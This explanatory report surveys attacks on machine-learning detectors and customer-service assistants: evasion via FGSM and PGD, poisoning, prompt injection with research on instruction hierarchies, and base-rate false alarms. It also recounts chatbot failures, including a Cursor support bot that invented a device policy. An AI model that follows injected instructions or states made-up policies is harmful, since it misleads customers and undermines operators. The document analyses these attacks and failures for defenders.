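# Attacks on machine-learning models in commercial cybersecurity and customer-service systems

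## How the systems work and where an attacker can reach them

Outsiders can send input to the machine-learning models that companies use in cybersecurity and customer service, and they can shape that input to get the decision they want. Cybersecurity products use models called detectors to score network traffic, files and messages for signs of an attack. Customer-service departments use chatbots and agents that answer questions, look up records and in some cases change an account. Most of these assistants now run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Research on attacks of this kind is called adversarial machine learning, and security products were among its first subjects. Researchers showed how to fool simple spam filters in 2004 and how to corrupt a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006, according to a taxonomy of attacks from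 the US standards institute (NIST, 2025).

NIST divides the field into predictive AI, whose models return a label or a number, and generative AI, whose models return text or images. Detectors mostly belong to the first group and assistants to the second. In March 2025 NIST judged that predictive systems were still the majority of industrial applications, while adoption of generative ones was rising. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) calls machine learning a foregone conclusion in network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), which watch network traffic and raise alerts about suspected attacks. Both statements are judgements, and firm counts are harder to find.

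Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) give a partial count of assistants in *When AI Meets the Web*. They searched a public archive of web pages for traces of 17 chatbot plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. Of 200 sites they checked by hand in September 2024, 125 had a chatbot that answered. They left out larger platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the figures describe small businesses and provide little information about banks or airlines.

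### From network packet to alert

Suppose an infected office computer is sending stolen files to an outside server. A sensor on the network copies the packets as they pass. Software groups the packets from each connection into a flow and computes numbers called features, such as the connection's duration, the number of bytes sent out and the size of the largest packet. A pre-processing step rescales the features and may drop some. The model uses the remaining features to compute a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the network intrusion detection system (NIDS) alerts an analyst, and a product that sits in the path of the traffic can also block the connection. An email filter works in much the same way, using features of the sender, links and wording to decide whether to quarantine a message. A malware detector uses properties of a program file.

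A little notation makes the later sections shorter. Write z for the real object (the flow, the file, the email), φ(z) for the features that the software extracts from it, f(φ(z)) for the model's score and τ for the threshold. The detector flags z when

f(φ(z)) > τ.

With a threshold τ of 0.80, a flow that scores 0.91 produces an alert and a flow that scores 0.74 does not. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic. On a busy network, even a small false positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged) can produce more alerts than analysts can review. The symbols z and φ come from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which uses f and τ for other quantities.

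A machine-learning model is rarely the whole product. Signature-based detection, the older method, compares traffic or files with stored patterns of known attacks. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, it raises few false alarms when the attacks are well defined, but it cannot catch new ones. Anomaly-based detection looks for departures from normal activity, so it can catch unknown attacks, but nobody can define the line between normal and abnormal very exactly, and false alarms are common. Researchers turned to machine learning largely to improve on that. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, says that firewalls and other rule-based tools are still in common use and that a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) can use both signature and anomaly detection. Neither work examines the components of a named vendor's product, so they do not establish how much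 any given product relies on a model.

An attacker also has to evade the rules, because a file that gets a low score from the model may still match a signature. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize one earlier attack on malware detectors because it left traces in the altered programs that simple checks without machine learning could find.

### From a customer's message to a reply

When a customer asks an online shop's assistant to send parcel 4471 to a new address, the message goes first to the shop's software, which assembles a single text for the model. The text usually opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on what the shop sells, what tone to take, and when to hand over to a person. Next comes the conversation so far, which must be stored and supplied again at every turn. Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks passages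 that match the question from help pages or product descriptions and adds them to the text. The customer's new message comes last.

The model continues the text. The continuation may be a reply to the customer or a request to call a tool, which is a function that, for example, looks up an order, changes an address or sends an email. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the function, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. For parcel 4471, the model might call two tools, one to find the order and one to change the address, before the customer sees a confirmation.

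This system also has fixed rules, since login, permissions and the tools themselves are conventional code. A careful developer will have that code check that the customer owns parcel 4471, whatever the model has requested. If the check is left to the model, anyone who can steer the model can redirect parcels.

Where the conversation history is stored between turns also matters, because a visitor can rewrite whatever is kept in their own browser. Kaya and colleagues found that some plugins kept the history on the website's or plugin company's server, and others left it with the provider of the language model. Eight kept it in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each message.

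### Where each attack enters

NIST classifies attacks by when in a model's life cycle they happen and by what the attacker controls. Applying this classification to the two systems above gives five attacks, which the following sections cover.

| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a detector already in use | Control over the malicious traffic, file or email |
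| Poisoning | The data from which a company trains or updates a model | A way to insert or alter some of that data |
| Model copying (NIST: model extraction) | The model's answers | The ability to send many inputs and see the results |
| Direct prompt injection | The customer's side of the conversation | An ordinary chat session |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the assistant retrieves or gets back from a tool | A place to write, such as a review, a ticket or a web page |

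Evasion needs the most care, because a good deal of published research tests something easier. The attacker starts from a malicious object z and looks for a changed object z' with

f(φ(z')) < τ,

where z' still does its harmful work. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions on the change. It must be one that the attacker can actually make: a program may, for example, tolerate extra instructions that do nothing but break if someone removes real ones. The malicious function must survive. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, the researchers settle for a set of automated tests that both versions must pass. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. And the change must outlast any clean-up that happens before the model runs, such as a tool that strips dead code.

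The difficulty arises because extraction, φ, discards information, and no formula leads from a list of numbers back to a working file or a valid stream of packets. Suppose a detector gives lower scores to flows whose largest packet is long. The attacker can increase the maximum packet length by padding one packet, but this also raises the total number of bytes and the average packet size, which may push the score back up. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. elShehaby and Matrawy, who use the padded packet as an example, add that the change must keep its effect through pre-processing as well as extraction.

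A researcher can attack a model in feature space, by editing its numerical inputs directly, or in problem space, by changing the real packets, files or emails. Editing the numbers is quick and shows that the model has a weak spot, but there may be no real traffic that produces those numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of these stayed in feature space. A network operator has little reason to worry about a high evasion rate from a feature-space attack until someone has reproduced it with real packets.

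Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker may want to make the model useless in general or make it fail only on certain inputs. A backdoor attack does the latter. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the malicious object, which NIST notes requires control over both. If owners retrain a detector on fresh traffic, each retraining gives the attacker another chance to poison it. Owners retrain because of concept drift, the change over time in normal or malicious behaviour that makes a trained model less accurate. Copying a model doesn't alter the target. The danger to a detector is mostly indirect, since the attacker can test attacks on a good copy before using them on the target.

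### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design, internal parameters and training data, and can calculate which small changes to the features lower the score fastest. Few criminals are in this position. NIST acknowledges this when it describes the purpose of white-box tests as finding out how a system holds up against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works through whatever the system exposes in normal use. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker might know the list of features but not the parameters, for example. NIST singles out cybersecurity as a field where this assumption of partial knowledge matters, because products there extract features before the model runs.

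Most black-box methods send the model an input, look at the score or verdict, adjust the input and send it again. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they require the least from the attacker, but that judgment seems hasty for a network intrusion detection system (NIDS). elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an outsider sees neither scores nor verdicts from a company's NIDS, whose alerts go to the company's analysts. A customer-service assistant, by contrast, answers every attempt, so the attacker can read the answer and try another wording.

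An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can still use a transfer attack. They collect data that resembles the target's, train their own model on it, craft a white-box attack against that model, and send the resulting input to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task on similar data often have similar boundaries between harmless and malicious inputs. The success rate has to be measured, and it depends on how closely the attacker can guess the target's data and features. elShehaby and Matrawy regard attacks that need no queries as the most practical kind against a NIDS, but they warn that changing traffic without a substitute model gives inconsistent results.

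### One stream of text

Prompt injection has a different cause. The shop's software joins the system prompt, the history, the retrieved passages and the customer's message into one sequence, with special markers to show where each part begins and ends. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an ordinary model the same token gets the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "refund" enters the model as the same numbers whether it appears in the operator's rules or in a stranger's product review. The model has to work out from the markers, the token's position and the surrounding words whether the token belongs to an instruction or to material for processing.

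Engineers have solved this problem in other systems. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language that programs use to query databases, into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that no input can become a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s.

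Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, do not work for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and so has no separate channel for instructions. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was.

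Model providers try to train models to make this distinction. Commercial models now learn an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks the user's text and the user's text outranks retrieved content. The simplest tests of how well this works involve no attack. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives an example in which the system prompt demands at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested many such conflicts, over matters such as language and capital letters, and found that models did not reliably follow the system prompt.

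Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested what the training teaches. They trained a GPT-3.5 model on hierarchy data and gave it requests that its system prompt told it to refuse. They then added a sentence that lifted the restriction, sometimes in the user's text and sometimes in the system prompt. A model that respects roles should obey that sentence only when it is in the system prompt. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's text and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model showed more of a difference, refusing 100% and 74% of the time. The training had apparently taught the model to react to a suspicious sentence regardless of where it appeared.

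The same researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and found that it used shortcuts. It recognised instructions partly by the type of task, so swapping the contents of the system and user parts left its answers largely unchanged. It also favoured text nearer the start. In one test, the model had to check a password and ignore the user's commands. Adding a few harmless general sentences before the operator's key instruction cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Many real system prompts open with such sentences.

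The missing label is evidently part of the cause, though many attacks still succeed against models that have it. Zverev and colleagues offer the best evidence, because they supplied the label and changed little else. They applied a fixed mathematical rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that "refund" in a review had a different embedding from "refund" in a rule, and then trained the models on ordinary instructions with no attacks among them. They measured the effect with a score from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), which tracks how often a model carries out a stray instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. Their models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than models that had only markers and a written explanation of which part was which. The success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark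 of indirect prompt injection, and from 45% to 36% on a harder one.

These are small or old models, so their failure rates should not be used as estimates for the systems that companies buy in late 2026. The experiments were also simpler than real customer service in one respect. Wang and colleagues tested only the case in which everything from the user counts as data, and Zverev and colleagues assumed that the developer knows in advance which text is instructions and which is data. A customer-service assistant has to take instructions from the customer and judge which of them to follow, and it would still have to make that judgement if the customer's text were perfectly labelled.

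OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'", comparing it with scams (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with a believable story, more than a simple order to ignore earlier instructions. A filter that looks for such orders would miss a false but plausible account of a lost parcel, because the account contains no command.

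## Errors in operation without an attacker

Detectors and customer-service assistants also make mistakes on input that nobody has tampered with. Attackers benefit from these mistakes, because analysts who are used to false alarms may ignore a real attack, and companies often respond to false alarms by making a detector less strict.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious flows and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 99 flows a day and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision (the share of flagged flows that are malicious) would be just under 1%. If each of the roughly 10,100 daily alerts took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 100 analysts working eight-hour days.

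The calculation works for any detector. Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are malicious, d the detection rate and α the false positive rate. Out of N flows, Nπ are malicious and the detector flags Nπd of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless and it flags N(1 − π)α of those. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

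For half the alerts to be real, true and false alerts must be equal in number, so πd = (1 − π)α. With the company's figures, this gives α = 0.0000099, or about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of its current false positive rate. As a rule of thumb, when attacks are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate to reach 50% precision. Catching all 100 malicious flows would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%.

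The alerts are still informative. An alert raises the probability that a given flow is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, a nearly thousandfold increase, even though the alert is probably false.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examined how the base-rate fallacy, the common habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging a test result, applies to computer security. Its example is a site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of the alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure falls to 58%.

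Even when an intrusion detector raises few enough alarms for one person to check, almost all of them may be false. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms, which one person could perhaps review. At most two real intrusions would be among the alarms, a precision of about 2%. He did not expect the proportion of real intrusions to rise, because faster computers produce more data and attacks were unlikely to grow as quickly.

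Axelsson's intrusion counts were assumptions, because real figures were hard to get, and the result also depends on what one counts. If an intruder generates 100 malicious flows, the detector has 100 chances to catch one, and the company may need only one true alert. A detector that caught 10% of those flows would still raise ten true alerts, so the company could set a much higher threshold. Axelsson accepted a version of this point, writing that his assumption that an attack touches a single event is weaker for anomaly detection that looks for someone using a stolen identity. But the company can't raise the threshold this way against an attacker who needs only one or two flows.

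Published test results can hide all of this. The imaginary company's detector classifies 99.9% of flows correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% correctly. A detector will also look more precise in testing than in operation if the test set has a larger share of malicious flows. If half the flows in a test set were malicious, this detector would have a precision of 99.9% with the same detection and false positive rates. A network operator who reads only that figure will badly underestimate the number of false alerts.

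Unrepresentative training data can also make the false positive rate itself far higher in the field than in the laboratory. Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, describe a case from their own work at a US government research laboratory. In 2012, encouraged by many academic papers that reported accuracies above 99%, their team began to build malware detectors from short sequences of bytes. The detector did well in the laboratory, but its first users in the field reported that it labelled everything as malware, and they did not want to keep it. All the harmless training files had come from a clean installation of Windows, so the model had learned to look for Microsoft's copyright notice. It therefore flagged legitimate software from other sources, which made up most of the legitimate software in the field. Holt and Raff add that the academic literature had left this problem unchallenged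 for decades.

### How analysts respond to false alarms

The arithmetic gives the number of false alarms but not how many a person will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on that question in intrusion detection, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He thought that staff in a civilian setting would probably ignore such a system completely. By that standard, the imaginary company's detector would still be unusable after a hundredfold cut in false positives.

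That inference is a bit strong, because an analyst can often dismiss an alert in seconds by looking at the addresses involved, while a false alarm in a steel mill may stop production. Still, the basic danger has long been known, and Axelsson cites a 1948 work for it. An intruder on a busy network has the same advantage as a burglar who follows the traditional advice to tackle an alarm during a building's normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and likely to be lax.

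A later paper, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centres, the teams that handle a company's alerts. They complained of excessive false positives but attributed most alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to find but the behaviour has an innocent explanation. For example, an administrator who copies a large database to a new server at midnight may look just like a thief. A better model would not necessarily help, because the network traffic does not show that the administrator had permission.

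This gives some support to the argument in Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives. A company cannot tell from the total number of false positives whether to retrain its model, add information about its own staff and schedules, or accept the alerts as a consequence of watching for that behaviour.

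Companies can reduce the load by checking in stages. Holt and Raff describe how large antivirus vendors and the US government handle large numbers of suspicious files by applying increasingly resource-intensive analysis to ever smaller subsets. Each stage raises the base rate for the next. The imaginary company's 10,100 alerts contain 99 real ones, so about 1% of the items that reach a second check are malicious, compared with 0.001% at the start. If the second check also catches 99% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 98 true alerts and 100 false ones. This raises precision from about 1% to nearly 50%, but the second check misses one more malicious flow.

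This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the second model relies on the same features as the first, it will tend to misclassify the same flows, and many more than 1% of the false alerts will survive. Holt and Raff say that their byte-based models were useful alongside ordinary products because the two made different mistakes, even though the models were less accurate than many of those products.

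### When the filter acts on its own mistakes

A false alert from a NIDS mostly wastes an analyst's time. An email filter usually acts without waiting for an analyst, so customers lose messages to its false positives. Two incidents in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, show how long such an error can last even when the vendor knows about it. A machine-learning model caused one and, by Microsoft's account, a rule about web addresses caused the other.

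In late April 2025, Exchange Online began to treat legitimate mail from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft, which tracked the incident as EX1064599, said a machine-learning model had misjudged the messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks", as quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*.

Accounts differ on when the problem began and where the messages went. Digitpatrox gives the start as 09:24 UTC on 25 April and reports that the filter moved messages to the junk folder. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that they went into quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox. Microsoft's incident title also mentions quarantine, according to Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-01 09:15)* (2025), which reproduces the company's notices to customers. It gives the start as 09:00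 Japanese time on 26 April, about 15 hours after Digitpatrox's time.

Microsoft fixed the problem by reverting to the previous version of the model. On 1 May, about six days after the problem began, it said its monitoring had confirmed the fix. Until then, administrators may have been able to let Gmail messages through with their own allow rules. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the error affected. It had ended a very similar incident the day before the Gmail problem began. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that from 22 to 24 April a model flagged legitimate Adobe emails, especially those with links to Adobe's sites, also because they resembled spam.

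The next long incident, EX1227432, started at 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026. Exchange Online marked legitimate messages as phishing and quarantined them. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule for URLs in messages, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing.

Several websites gave a different account. Rankiteo's *Microsoft* (2026), for example, attributes the quarantines to an overly aggressive machine-learning model that Microsoft had updated to catch new phishing threats. Microsoft's notices mention no model in connection with this incident, whereas in April 2025 the company openly named one. A model may have helped to produce the rule or worked alongside it, but without evidence of that, the February 2026 quarantines should not count as a machine-learning failure.

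They were also harder to undo. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) preserves Microsoft's updates in order. By the evening of 5 February, Microsoft had put the affected URLs on an allow list, and early the next day it expected new messages to get through. On 7 February some customers reported fresh quarantines. Two days later Microsoft found a fault in the unblocking of some URLs, which it had to fix before it could release the held messages. It did not confirm until 12 February that the incident was causing no more quarantines. It gave the official end as 14:00 UTC that day, seven and a half days after the start, but at 16:46 UTC it reported that a small portion of messages still awaited review.

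The closing notice told customers that the quarantined messages should have arrived. A week's delay in receiving an invoice may still have caused damage. IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?* (2026) mentions delayed contracts and missed deadlines, but it names no company and gives no numbers, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

Restoring an earlier model changes how the filter treats new mail in one step. Microsoft's status updates from February 2026 describe work on individual URLs but do not mention a return to the earlier rule, which may help explain why new quarantines continued for days. Messages already in quarantine needed separate attention. Testing each filter update on a small share of mail first might have limited either incident. Replacing models with rules would not have protected customers from long disruptions.

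A detector's mistake can also affect the ordinary software around it. On 4 September 2026, an anti-spam model wrongly triggered rules that slow down suspicious traffic, according to an AI-generated summary in IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026). For about seven hours, some customers had delays exchanging mail with outside organisations and saw server-busy errors.

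### Wrong answers to customers

A customer who asks an assistant about a refund usually cannot tell whether the answer is correct, and may spend money based on it. The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and, a few days later, a ticket back. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading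 words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for the information on its website whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer through the link, because he saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

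The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal did not decide whether well-written terms could have protected the airline.

The decision in the Air Canada case doesn't show that a language model invented a policy, although people often cite it as an example of this. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply, or the policy may have changed without anyone updating the reply.

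In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming tool from the company Anysphere, found that switching computers logged them out. One emailed customer support and got a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a new security policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Users who relied on several computers complained online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then explained on Reddit that an AI support bot had given a wrong answer and that a change to login security had probably caused the logouts. The company said it would label AI replies to support emails.

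The invented policy did harm because it was plausible. Many software companies limit the number of devices a customer can use, and such a limit would have explained the customer's unexpected logouts. If the help pages do not cover a problem like this, a language model may give a likely explanation unless its training or instructions lead it to admit that it does not know. Retrieval from the help pages reduces this risk when the right page exists, but it can also fetch an outdated page, and the assistant may then repeat a policy that no longer applies.

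Many companies use a model to sort incoming messages into queues such as billing, deliveries and fraud, and the model can send a message to the wrong queue. The base rate matters here too. Suppose a bank receives 50,000 messages a day, of which 50 report that someone has taken over the customer's account. A sorter that recognises 95% of these reports, and wrongly sends 1% of all other messages to the fraud team, will give the team about 48 real reports and 500 irrelevant messages a day. The other two or three customers will wait in an ordinary queue while a thief uses their account. Making the sorter more sensitive would catch more of these reports, but it would also send the fraud team more irrelevant messages.

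A handover to staff can fail in several ways. The assistant may keep answering when it should stop, because it has underestimated how serious the problem is. It may transfer the customer without passing on the conversation, so that the customer has to start again. Or it may tell the customer that a colleague will phone, but not use the tool that creates the request. This last failure is easy to miss because the transcript reads like a successful conversation. To find it, a company has to compare the assistant's messages with its tool logs.

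### Whether an assistant gets it right every time

Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, an assistant can handle a request correctly in one conversation and get it wrong in the next. A single test is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will perform with thousands of customers. Researchers measure consistency by running each task several times and counting the tasks that succeed on every run.

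*tau-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants in simulated retail and airline customer service. One language model plays the customer, while the assistant under test has a set of company policies and tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that a correct solution would have produced, so an assistant that is friendly but issues the wrong refund fails. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half the tasks. In retail, its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures do not describe the assistants on sale in late 2026, but a company should still ask how often an assistant leaves the records correct and how reliably it does so when a task is repeated.

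Two assistants with the same average can differ widely on this measure. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, so it gets all eight attempts right on only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of tasks. The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its figure is 90%. The company can find the tasks the second assistant fails by testing and send those requests to staff. The first assistant will pass most individual tests, but its failures will be unpredictable.

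Inconsistency also favours people who keep trying, which a fraudster is more likely to do than an honest customer. If an assistant grants an improper refund in 2% of conversations, the probability that it does so at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

### How fixing false alarms can help attackers

Air Canada and Cursor learned of their mistakes because customers complained. Users also complain about a detector's false positives, often within hours. A missed attack produces no complaint at the time, and the company may learn of it months later or never. Adjusting a detector in response to complaints therefore tends to make it more lenient.

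From the start, antivirus vendors have designed their products to keep false positives low. Holt and Raff explain that the companies first sold to home users, who would abandon a product that kept interrupting them over harmless programs. Researchers later adopted the same goal. Holt and Raff consider it reasonable for consumers but unsuitable for some government work, because an investigator who already believes that a computer is infected would rather check many harmless files than miss the malicious one. Many antivirus products return only a yes or no, so the investigator cannot accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. A score would at least let them rank the files and start with the most suspicious.

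The simplest way to cut false positives is to raise the threshold. Suppose the imaginary company raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, and the false positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000 while detection falls from 99% to 80%. The analysts now receive 80 true alerts and 100 false ones a day, instead of 99 and 10,000. They can investigate every alert properly, so the company may well be safer overall. But it now misses 20 malicious flows a day instead of one. A malicious flow that scores 0.91 used to raise an alert and now passes without any disguise. An attacker whose flow scores 0.97 now has to lower the score by just over 0.02 to avoid an alert, instead of just over 0.17.

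Exemptions carry a different risk because they can bypass the model. During the Gmail incident, a rule allowing all Gmail messages would have restored the missing mail, but it would also have admitted phishing from Gmail accounts, which anyone can open. If the administrator forgot to delete the rule, this gap would have remained after Microsoft restored the older model. Exempting one known correspondent is much safer than exempting a whole email provider, though it takes more work to maintain and does not help if a criminal takes over that correspondent's account.

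Allow lists for URLs involve the same choice. In February 2026, the filter blocked links to file-sharing services such as Dropbox, among others, according to Rankiteo. Exempting an entire service of this kind would let through legitimate links, but also links to any malicious file that a criminal stored there. Some of Microsoft's detections override the customer's allow list when the filter classes a message as "high confidence phish", IBTimes UK reports. This protects customers from their own careless exemptions but leaves them fewer ways to recover legitimate mail that the filter wrongly puts in this class.

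During training or tuning, a model can also learn to give low scores to anything that resembles a particular harmless program, which in effect exempts those files. Researchers exploited this weakness in 2019 to bypass the antivirus product Cylance. Holt and Raff's first detector had the same flaw by accident. It treated Microsoft's copyright notice as a sign of a harmless file, so a malware author could have improved a program's chances of avoiding detection by including the notice.

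## Evading network intrusion detection

An attacker can add a copyright notice to a malicious program without changing what it does, but has less freedom to alter network traffic, because the timing, size and order of the packets are often part of how an attack works. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that most research on evading network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) avoids this difficulty by changing the model's input features directly. A few recent studies try to make only changes that an intruder could make to real packets, and they also report large falls in detection.

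### How a gradient attack works

A gradient attack uses the model's gradients to find the small change to an input that most increases the model's error. Let x = φ(z) be the features of a malicious flow, and let L be the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce L, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes x to increase L.

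The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one number per feature, which gives the rate at which L rises as that feature increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first developed for images, uses only the signs of these numbers:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L).

Every feature moves by the same amount, ε, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. Researchers usually rescale the features first, so that ε represents a comparable change in a duration and in a byte count.

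A simple model shows why this works. Suppose the model multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to get s, and converts s to a score with f = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a malicious flow, the attack lowers each feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises each feature that has a negative weight by ε. This reduces s by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Take 30 features whose weights have an average absolute value of 0.5, and a flow that scores 0.91 (s = 2.31). Changing one typical feature by 0.1 lowers the score only to about 0.906. Changing all 30 by 0.1 lowers s by 1.5 and the score to 0.69, well below a threshold of 0.80. The attack therefore depends on being able to change many features at once, each in the direction that lowers the score.

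In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, so the best direction at x may be a poor one slightly further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. For the same ε, PGD usually does more damage than FGSM.

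Both methods need white-box access because the attacker has to calculate the gradient. They also fail on decision trees, which classify a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "did it last more than two seconds?" A tree's score changes only when a feature crosses one of these cut-offs, so there is no gradient to follow. An attacker can still build the attack on a neural network and hope that it transfers to the tree.

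### Why the new numbers may match no real traffic

To use x', an intruder needs a real flow z' that has those features and still carries out the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues named the task of finding z' the inverse feature-mapping problem. elShehaby and Matrawy give several reasons why it may have no solution for network traffic.

Some features can take only certain values. A yes-or-no flag cannot exceed 1, and a protocol number cannot rise by a tenth because protocols are identified by whole numbers. An intruder could change the destination address, but the traffic would no longer reach the victim. Other features describe the victim's replies, such as the number of packets and bytes sent back and the time between packets. The intruder can change these only by provoking a different reply.

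Features also depend on one another. A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. Suppose an attack follows the gradient and changes these features to 11 packets, 4,500 bytes and a mean of 550 bytes. No flow can have these features, because 4,500 bytes in 11 packets gives a mean of about 409 bytes. Similarly, a flow with a fixed number of packets cannot last longer if all the gaps between packets become shorter.

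In practice, the intruder must use a real flow whose features are close to x' and accept whatever else changes. In the simple model above, padding one packet lowers s by 0.30 because the maximum packet is longer, but raises it by 0.08 because of the extra bytes and by 0.30 because of the larger average. Overall, s rises by 0.08, and the score rises from 0.91 to about 0.92. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, such side effects have no particular direction, so they may help or hurt the intruder.

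The altered traffic must also still work. If a packet's header gives the wrong length, the receiving computer discards it. If the intruder edits the contents of a packet that carries an SQL injection, the injection will probably fail. elShehaby and Matrawy think changes to packets will more than likely break either the connection or the attack. That seems too pessimistic for changes that leave the contents alone, such as adding a pause between packets, or for padding that the sender's software records correctly in the header. They make a stronger point, citing a 2023 survey by He, Kim and Asghar, when they say that published attacks on NIDS models do not properly check whether the altered traffic is still malicious.

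### What an intruder would need

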